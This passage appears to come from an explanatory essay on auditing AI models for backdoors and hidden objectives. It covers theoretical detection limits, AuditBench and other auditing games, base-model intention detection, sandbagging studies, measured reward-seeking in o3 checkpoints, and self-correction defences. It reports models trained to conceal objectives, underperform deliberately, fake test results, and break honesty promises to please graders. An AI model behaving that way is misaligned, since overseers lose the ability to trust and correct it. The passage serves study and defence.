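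No known example meets all these conditions. The colliding inputs in random layers come closest on hardness, but every clean network of that kind has them, so they don't distinguish one model from another. In the wolf experiment, the trigger arose by accident, but it was an instruction that appeared in every training example. The researchers had also given the teacher its preference on purpose. The sycophantic student's teacher had likewise been trained to be sycophantic.

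The lack of known examples is weak evidence that none exist, because efficient auditors would not notice one. The trace argument is a better reason to doubt that ordinary training cryptographically hides patterns learned from the data. It gives much less assurance about behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, where deceptive alignment would appear.

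## Can explaining the mechanism reveal what tests miss?

Random tests almost never hit a rare trigger, and a relearned copy doesn't help if it fails on the same inputs as the original. An auditor with white-box access can also examine how the model computes a particular answer. If the model processes a triggered input in an unusual way, the auditor may notice this without knowing the trigger or having a clean model for comparison. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic and prove that such a defence works for decision trees.

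### An unusually deep leaf

A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit it reads next. The path ends at a leaf, which holds the output. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and its inputs are uniformly random. An input reaches a given leaf at depth 30 only if it has particular values in 30 positions, which happens about once in a billion tries. The chance of reaching any leaf at depth 30 or deeper is therefore below one in a million, so an auditor who flags every input that does so will raise very few false alarms.

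This check works because a rare backdoor needs a deep leaf. Suppose the trigger leads to a leaf at depth 10 in the original tree and to one at depth d in the backdoored tree. Any input that matches the trigger on all the bits along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on that input too. The two paths test at most 10 + d bits, so the trees disagree on at least 2^(−(10+d)) of all inputs. If the backdoor affects fewer than one input in a trillion, d must be at least 30, and the auditor flags the trigger.

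A lower threshold catches backdoors that are less rare. To win the game between attacker and defender 99% of the time, the auditor can flag every input that reaches depth 17 or deeper. This covers every backdoor that affects fewer than one input in ten billion, but it also falsely flags up to 0.8% of clean inputs. The auditor needs no labelled examples, and the check takes about as long as running the tree once.

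The proof assumes the bits are independent. In real loan applications, thirty answers might usually occur together, and then many honest applicants would land in a deep leaf. The proof also assumes a random trigger, which very likely reaches a shallow leaf in the original tree. An attacker who could choose the trigger might pick an input that already lands in a deep leaf and cut off that branch. The input would then land in a shallower leaf with a different output, and the check could miss it.

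### Ordinary gates, extraordinary input

A Boolean formula combines its input bits through AND, OR and NOT gates. The obvious way to extend the decision-tree defence to formulas is to flag any pattern in a gate's inputs that would be rare on random data. Christiano and colleagues describe a formula, found by Thomas Read, that defeats this check.

With 100 input bits, the clean formula outputs 1 if bits 99 and 100 are both 1. The backdoored formula starts with r₁ = x₁ and then computes, for each k from 2 to 99,

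r_k = (r_{k−1} OR (x₁₀₀ AND x_k)) AND x_k.

Its output is r₉₉. If the last bit is 1, every r_k equals x_k, so the output is x₉₉, the same as the clean formula's. If the last bit is 0, r_k is 1 only if the first k bits are all 1, so the output is 1 only if the first 99 bits are all 1, while the clean formula always outputs 0. The two formulas therefore disagree on exactly one of about 10³⁰ inputs, the string of 99 ones followed by a zero.

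On that input, each OR gate receives a 1 from the previous step and a 0 from the AND gate beside it. This pattern is common, since every gate receives each possible pattern on at least one in eight random inputs. Only the combination of values across the formula is rare. For example, r₅₀ is 1 while the last bit is 0, which happens on about one in two quadrillion random inputs.

An auditor who checked that pair of values together would catch the trigger, but would first have to know which values to compare. Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting the formula before checking it. An equivalent version is

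(x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND x₉₉) OR (x₉₉ AND x₁₀₀),

in which the first bracket is almost never 1. They don't have a general method for finding such a revealing version. For arbitrary circuits, their impossibility theorem implies that no efficient method can always succeed, under the same cryptographic assumptions.

### No coincidence without a reason

Auditors might still hope that a revealing description always exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a "no-coincidence principle": if an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up 10% of the decimals of π, but if the digit 3 made up 11%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

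The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never map two inputs to the same output. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit and an advice string, such that:

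- For every circuit with property P, some advice string of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

Property P would be very unlikely to hold by chance in a random circuit. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of their outputs has a one in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros. We would expect about a thousand such outputs, and the chance of getting none is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have the property for a good reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, and an advice string could contain this explanation.

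ARC first considered a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. But a verifier could confirm this well enough by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. A verifier for property P can't rely on random sampling when n is large. With n = 100, a typical random circuit violates P on only about one in 10³⁰ of the inputs that end in 100 zeros, so it would almost certainly pass the same random tests as a circuit that has the property.

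ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, and it remains open. In the Alignment Forum version of the post, ARC notes that its confidence in its wider research programme depends partly on the conjecture. Glauber De Bona showed in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Replacing the 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has property P by chance. Researchers might still find a particular verifier that seems to work.

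Some surprising facts are true by chance. Hilton, one of ARC's researchers, points out that ten bits can specify any one of about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and the principle doesn't imply that any of them has an explanation.

### An explanation that exists but stays out of reach

If something like the conjecture holds for neural networks, a model's surprising properties have explanations that a computer can check. ARC's main example of such a property is that a trained model has a far lower error on its training data than a model with random weights. A developer could supply an explanation along with the model, and the auditor could run the verifier on both. People might not be able to read the explanation, which could be as large as the model.

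Such a verifier would be weaker than a proof checker, because it may also accept circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Whether its output ends in n zeros then depends only on those 2n bits, and by the same kind of estimate, the circuit has property P with probability about 37%. The verifier must accept such circuits when they have the property, and it may be unable to distinguish them from those that don't.

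This weakness matters if someone is hiding a backdoor. An attacker could start with the circuit that flips every bit and alter it so that a single input violates P. The conjecture doesn't guarantee that the verifier would reject the altered circuit, because its second condition only concerns random circuits.

An explanation can also be infeasible to find, even if it is short. The original key would be a short explanation of Christiano and colleagues' obfuscated programs, but no efficient auditor can recover it from the code. For this reason, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, accepts that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

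The Alignment Research Center therefore wants to build the explanation while the model trains. In the version described in its paper *Competing with sampling*, an explaining algorithm receives the same random numbers as the learner and may run for about as long. If it took exactly as long, the total computing time would double. An auditor would need access to the training process and some assurance that nobody had tampered with the random numbers.

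A short description may also be too slow to use. The rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed fully determine AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human examples. But predicting its moves from that description would require repeating the training.

### Proofs about 151 small transformers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove something about its behavior on all inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to take four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They studied the weights and found that the networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whichever number gets the most. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

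They then wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network. The simplest runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A strategy that treats the network's attention and copying steps separately takes about 34 million operations and guarantees 95.3%. Strategies that use more of the explanation take around two million operations, but the best of those they highlight guarantees only about 70%.

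The guarantees weaken because the explanation is incomplete. Each part of the network also contains small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors can grow quickly from one part to the next, even when the actual errors are small. This is a serious obstacle for larger networks because they have many more parts.

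Even the 95.3% guarantee would be of little use against a backdoor, because it allows wrong answers on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a single wrong answer may be enough for a backdoor. The exhaustive proof would catch a single wrong answer, but it is possible only because the networks have so few possible inputs.

### Estimating instead of proving

A heuristic estimator replaces the worst-case assumption with a best guess. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it, and returns an estimate. It treats parts of the expression as independent unless an argument shows a connection. Suppose the expression is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, the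 estimator uses the average value of 4.5 for each digit and returns 90. A proof that the digit from √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and proofs for all twenty digits bring it to the true value, 78. Ideally, the estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, since it could otherwise correct them. But one natural way to formalize this requirement leads to a problem believed to be infeasible, even for products of Gaussian variables.

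Auditors who understand a model's structure can estimate the probability of events too rare to sample. In an example from *Competing with sampling*, a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. An auditor who knows this can multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating them separately takes about three million samples in total, while observing the catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸.

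ARC also requires these estimates to be made without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a model outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. A sampler would estimate its average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator whose initial estimate was 0 would count only those 100 inputs and return 100/2ⁿ, unless it had an explanation of why the model outputs 1 elsewhere. Passing the tests would therefore barely raise the estimate for a model that behaves well only when tested.

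ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the belief that such an estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling in the same amount of time, given a suitable explanation no longer than about the size of the model. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieved this for one kind of network without an explanation. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and computes an approximate distribution of the neurons' values at each layer, without ever running the network on an input. It tracks averages, how pairs of neurons vary together, and some departures from a Gaussian distribution.

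The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method that, for a fixed depth and a sufficiently small target error, is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did particularly well on rare events. With roughly the computation needed for N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, whereas N samples would usually not include the event at all.

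But these networks had random weights and no training. The accuracy guarantee is an average over random weights, so it doesn't cover weights that training or an attacker has arranged. Training can create higher-order patterns that the method ignores, and an estimator would need advice about which ones to track. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it in an estimate.

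### Several explanations for one network

Interpretability researchers often assume that each behaviour has one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough that they could try every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR by checking that at least one bit is 1 and that they are not both 1. It can also check whether only the first bit is 1 or only the second is.

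Some researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the matching change in the neurons, and check whether the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on the XOR network, and both passed this test perfectly. Each algorithm also matched several different groups of neurons.

Other researchers first look for a circuit, here meaning a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they also found several ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, all consistent with the neurons' values. The standard tests could not show which explanation was right.

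An auditor may not need a unique explanation if the one they have accounts for every input. Méloux and colleagues could check all four inputs of the XOR network, but researchers who study large models have to rely on samples. In the formula with the hidden chain, the explanation "bits 99 and 100 are both 1" would agree with the output on any sample anyone could realistically draw, but it would leave out the part of the formula that responds to the trigger.

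## How well do auditors find hidden objectives in language models?

Researchers measure how well audits of language models work by installing an objective or a backdoor in a model and having someone else look for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) calls this an auditing game when the searchers are teams of people who haven't been told what to look for. Because the researchers know what they installed, they can count the successful audits and study why the others failed.

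### Four teams and one objective

Samuel Marks and co-workers at Anthropic ran an auditing game in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which automatically grade a language model's answers during training. Reward models make systematic errors, and a model that exploits these errors gets high scores for answers that people don't want.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described such errors as established findings. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the errors, and it began to exploit others that had appeared only in the documents. This suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it to conceal the objective when asked about it.

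Three of the four teams found the objective. All three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The successful teams tried unusual prompts, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.

Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed. The training data also contained documents that explicitly described the errors, which gave teams with access to the data an unusually direct clue. An objective that arose without such documents would be harder to find by searching the data.

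### Fifty-six models with a secret

People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

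They installed each behaviour in two ways. Some models trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The others trained on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the assistant had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to keep it secret. They collected prompts that led to admissions and rewrote the answers to remove them. Half of the models learned only to imitate the rewritten answers. The other half also learned to avoid the original admissions, which made them more secretive. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of installing them and two kinds of secrecy training produced 56 models.

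The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The researchers told it that its target had a planted behaviour. It could chat with the target and give it instructions, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, or roughly 19,000 words, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of target model and tool.

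Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the target. With prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. Each also has an assisted version, in which a second language model writes many varied prompts and runs them all.

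| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| One of the same three tools without assistance | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Test conversations recorded by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The target's training method mattered at least as much as the tool. Assisted text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. Since it averaged 58% overall, it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models trained on conversations. A likely reason is that a model trained on documents about itself can reproduce similar documents when it continues raw text.

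The average success rate across all the tools ranged from 51.3% on document-trained models with weaker secrecy training to 22.2% on conversation-trained models with stronger secrecy training. On that hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Five of the tools read or changed the target's internal activity, which requires white-box access. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by three to four points. An auditor can always ignore extra information, so these tools must have led the agent to investigate badly.

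### Evidence that the agent had but didn't use

One reason Sheshadri and colleagues found is that the agent sometimes barely used a tool. For example, it never tried unassisted text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Another is that when it had prefilling, it often made the target start with words the target would probably have produced anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. When it had the Petri conversations, it found the tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and many of their questions were about ideas from the summaries. Steering towards honesty made some targets admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads.

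The agent also had trouble turning a clue into the right guess. One target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint. But the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for faked results.

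In the successful cases, the tool's output gave the agent a specific question to investigate. Without extra tools, the agent rarely discovered that one model flatters Anthropic researchers. With assisted user sampling, that model wrote user messages in which the user said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with weaker secrecy training.

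These success rates come from a task that is easier than most real audits. The agent was told that each model had a hidden behaviour. Because all 56 models did, the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none. A run could also count as successful even if it included nine wrong guesses.

### Intentions in ordinary answers

An auditor may have only harmless-looking answers to examine. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) tested whether such answers still contain a trace of a hidden intention. Amram gave Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, a hidden instruction saying that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, and should therefore be helpful and honest. The model then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after a cashier gives too much change.

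Amram filtered out any answer that looked suspicious. In separate tests where the model could cause harm, it did no more harm than it did without the instruction, so an auditor had no bad behaviour to catch.

The detector is a base model, meaning a language model that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. Amram placed a description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user above each conversation and measured how probable the base model considered the answer x. Repeating this with a neutral description gives the score

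log P(x | harmful description) − log P(x | neutral description),

which Amram added up over 30 answers. The auditor needs only the answers and a suitable base model, not the weights of the model under investigation.

Amram reports the results as an AUC, the probability that a random batch of answers from the secretly harmful model gets a higher score than one from the ordinary model. Guessing gives 0.5, and the base model reached 0.94. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.94 corresponds to an advantage of about 0.73. GPT-4.1, which judged which instruction had produced the answers, reached 0.48, and the model that had written the answers reached 0.36 as a judge.

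Testing answers in batches helps because each answer provides little evidence. In a related test with number lists, detecting subliminal traces of a love of owls or trains from a single list gave an AUC of 0.62. If the evidence from each list is independent, the distance between the two bell curves grows with the square root of the number of lists, so 30 lists should give an AUC of about 0.95, close to the 0.96 that Amram measured.

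The detector also worked when the base model came from a different developer. Qwen2.5's base model reached 0.82 on Olmo's answers about the dilemmas. Qwen's assistant model reached only 0.61, although Amram gave it the exact hidden instructions. Amram suggests that base models resemble each other because they learn from similar text, while assistant training varies more between developers.

The auditor still needs to guess the intention. When Amram used a vague description of an assistant with some hidden intention, the detector separated the harmful model from the ordinary one just as well. But it also flagged a model that openly expressed a love of owls, so it was mostly detecting that the model had received an instruction. Given six possible instructions and 30 answers, the base model picked the right instruction 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The traces were much clearer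 than that result suggests, because someone with the exact instructions and the original model's probabilities could identify every hidden intention from ten answers.

With a threshold at the midpoint between the two bell curves, an auditor would catch about 86% of secretly harmful models but also wrongly flag about 14% of ordinary ones. Amram found that the raw scores overstate the evidence and calibrating them requires samples from the audited model under each hypothesis.

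All these intentions came from an instruction, but a real hidden objective would more likely come from training. Amram did train new models on the filtered answers, and could still distinguish those trained on the secretly harmful model's answers from controls with an AUC of 0.94. But these new models were no more harmful than the controls, so the experiment shows only that a trace can survive training. It doesn't show that the detector can find objectives that drive behaviour. The secretly loyal models described earlier did learn their loyalty in training, and audits of them mostly failed, even when the audits included text generated from the base model.

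### Finding a backdoor and switching it off

In 2024 Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when a backdoored language model was about to misbehave. Each probe is a direction in the model's internal activity, computed by contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model is doing something dangerous. An auditor can compute this direction without knowing the backdoor's trigger.

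In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether the same kind of direction could switch a backdoor off. They pushed the internal activity of 16 backdoored models, with up to eight billion parameters, along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a user who needs this defence doesn't know the trigger.

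The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because a direction can indicate misbehaviour without controlling it. Harabor and colleagues also warn that pushing a model along a direction can damage its written answers in ways that multiple-choice tests miss, so a repair may look more successful than it is.

Recovering a backdoor is also harder than noticing that a model has one. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) compares detection methods on several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade them. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably recovered the backdoor.

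Knowing what a backdoor does helps an auditor only a little in finding its trigger, such as the year being 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the bad action. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produce the action, then interpreted those changes with a sparse autoencoder. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Access to training data can make a related task easier. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used a method that needs no labelled examples to identify a trait hidden in a poisoned dataset.

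### Models that underperform on purpose

Jordan Taylor and co-workers published an auditing game about hidden capabilities in late 2025. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. The other team could not reliably tell which ones.

Black-box tests failed because the underperforming models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Mahran's theorem describes the extreme case, in which the imitation is exact. Probes of the models' internal activity looked more promising, but the first team could train its models in ways that made the probes give wrong results.

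Further training was the most effective way to bring out the hidden capability. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the underperforming models' full ability. However, the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what a model can do, since the training reveals the capability in either case.

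### An objective that nobody installed

Researchers chose the hidden structure in the experiments so far. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead looked for an objective that ordinary training might have produced. They studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run of reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

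A model trained in this way might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. These two aims produce identical behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. If the copies then behave differently, their beliefs about these preferences must affect their behaviour. The method is similar to flipping one input bit of a parity network, but it changes a belief instead of a bit.

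In one test, o3 could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

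Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless preferences, such as which style of loop to use in a program. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader against users or developers more often, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. Later versions resolved conflicts between two parties other than the grader much as earlier ones did, which makes it less likely that they had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

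As a check, the researchers applied the method to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward. This version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Simpler tests have weaknesses that this method avoids. An auditor could state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and choose whatever they expect the evaluator to approve. An auditor could also read the reasoning the model writes before it acts, but this can miss some cases. In tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 acted to please graders in 39% to 42% of transcripts but wrote about graders in only 30% to 32%.

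The auditor needs permission to train copies of the model, and must already suspect that its objective involves its grader. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other goal, which is the case that matters for deceptive alignment. Still, this is evidence that ordinary training can produce an objective that normal behaviour doesn't reveal, and that an auditor with a good hypothesis can measure it.

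### How to read a miss and a find

The makers of these models installed the hidden behaviour with ordinary training or an instruction, not cryptography, so no known theorem prevents an efficient auditor from finding it. In AuditBench, the researchers could confirm every behaviour by giving the model situations designed to bring it out, so when the agent missed one, it had failed to think of the right situation.

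More searching would help in such cases. One model in AuditBench expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the agent identified this in only one of 16 runs with ordinary chat. If each run has a one in 16 chance of succeeding, 36 runs give a 90% chance of at least one success. The auditor would then have up to 360 guesses to check, but testing a specific guess is much easier than thinking of it. With assisted text completion, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. Doing 36 times as many runs would make no practical difference if the behaviour were locked behind a 100-bit password.

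A stronger investigator would probably also do better. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when Anthropic released it in 2025, and many of its failures came from misjudging which clue to follow. The AuditBench scores therefore probably understate how well auditors can do on the same models in late 2026.

The successes also depended on how each behaviour got into the model. Models trained on documents reproduced similar documents, and the model that flatters Anthropic researchers imitated the users in its training conversations. In Amram's experiment, an instruction shifted the wording of the answers, and when Amram reworded the instructions that mention owls and trains, the signal sometimes became much weaker. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, so an objective that develops gradually over a long training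 run may be harder to find.

Researchers also check that a model shows the intended hidden behaviour before using it in a benchmark. This excludes any objective that nobody knows how to bring out, so the success rate on such a benchmark does not estimate the share of all hidden objectives that auditors would find.

### What evaluators say they can rule out

When a company audits its own models, nobody knows in advance whether they have hidden objectives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe hidden misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what the developer intends, that affects their behaviour everywhere. For severe hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. This difference is consistent with the limits of random tests, which can miss behaviour that appears only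 in certain contexts.

The first claim rests on four arguments: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and direct tests of those models. Each argument alone supports only a verdict of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and combining them can support a stronger conclusion only to the extent that they don't share a weakness. For example, if models often recognise tests and behave better in them, both the current tests and the experience with earlier models could be misleading. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. It also lists the possibilities that its models have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes and that context-dependent misalignment is harder to find than expected.

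METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, had raised a similar concern a year earlier. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low but warned that misaligned reasoning could go unnoticed in Anthropic's evaluations.

In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed the newer report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They again agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods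 would detect a higher level of risk. Their conclusion becomes less reassuring as models improve, because it depends mainly on limited capabilities.

The reviewers had less access than the weakest team in Marks's auditing game, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. After reading examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to happen under different terms.

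## What protects a user who cannot detect the backdoor?

A user who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to get safe answers from it. Suppose a network agrees with some parity on 99% of all 100-bit strings, and an attacker chose the other 1%. To find the right label for a string x, the user draws a random string r, adds it to x bit by bit modulo 2, and runs the network on x + r and on r. For a parity, the sum of these two labels modulo 2 is the label of x. Since x + r and r are each uniformly random, the network mislabels each with probability 1%, so the sum is wrong at most 2% of the time. A majority vote over 11 independent draws of r is wrong less than once in ten million.

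This technique, called self-correction, goes back to 1980s work on getting reliable results from programs that are correct on most inputs. It takes 22 runs of the network instead of one. The user almost never runs the network on x itself, so someone who has bought a trigger gains nothing by submitting it. The user also doesn't need to know whether any triggers exist.

### Cleaning a whole model

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops self-correction into a general defence against backdoors. The paper compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Its definition of safety requires the user to end up with essentially the same answers whichever model the supplier delivered, as long as that model was accurate enough. The user can check the accuracy on a modest number of fresh examples, and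 has to assume only that the true labels follow a suitable kind of rule.

In the game that Christiano and colleagues study, the attacker chooses the original function, but the trigger is drawn at random. In the self-correction setting, the attacker may choose the trigger but not the true labels. Self-correction therefore protects against an attacker who looks for the most useful input to corrupt, while relearning and voting do not.

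One version of the defence produces an entire clean model. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, and the method works if every weight in the true rule is either zero or at least τ in size. The user queries the supplied model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to list the parities with large weights, then discards the model and estimates each listed parity's weight from trusted examples. An accurate model must have nearly the same weights as the true rule, so the supplier can't change the list, and the new weights don't come from the supplier.

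Querying the suspect model can save the user a lot of computation. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every rule that depends on about log n of n input bits if it sees only random examples. But a user who can also query an accurate model can rebuild such a rule in polynomial time. The proof requires the model's error rate to be at most (τ/12)². For a decision tree of depth six, τ is 1/32, so the model may be wrong on at most one input in about 147,000.

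### Cleaning one answer

If the user needs only one answer, cleaning that answer can take less work than cleaning the whole model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do this for models that output numbers, when the true value is close to a linear function of n numerical inputs and the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. The method for bits does not work here because x − r may lie outside the region, where the model could return anything.

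Instead, the user draws a random point in the region, then a second point on the line that runs from x through the first. The model's answers at these two points determine a straight line, which the user extends back to x. Repeating this and taking the median protects against occasional bad answers.

The second point must also look like a random point of the region, so the user can't pick it uniformly at random along the line. In a 100-dimensional ball, a random point lies within half a radius of the centre with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If x is the centre, a point picked uniformly along the line would be that close half the time, and an attacker could corrupt that small inner region without affecting the model's measured accuracy. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* gives a sampling rule that avoids this.

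The number of runs doesn't depend on n, and the user needs no labelled examples, while learning the linear function from scratch would take about n of them. But extending the line magnifies errors by a factor of 20n in the proof. If a model estimates house prices from 100 numbers and the user wants every answer to be within $1,000, most of the model's answers must be within 50 cents of the true price. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version that uses some labelled examples makes this factor grow only as about n^0.9 and stops the attacker from pushing the average answer in one direction.

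For polynomials of degree d, the user queries d + 1 points on the line and fits a curve, but the errors then grow much faster. With 100 inputs and degree two, the error factor in the proof is over a billion. Some growth is unavoidable if the user has to recover the true polynomial's value. For example, 1 − |x|² averages about 0.02 over a 100-dimensional ball but equals 1 at the centre. If this is the true polynomial, a model that always returns 0 is nearly right at most points but off by 1 at the centre. The user can't tell from querying the model whether the true polynomial is 1 − |x|² or 0.

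### Why this doesn't work for every network

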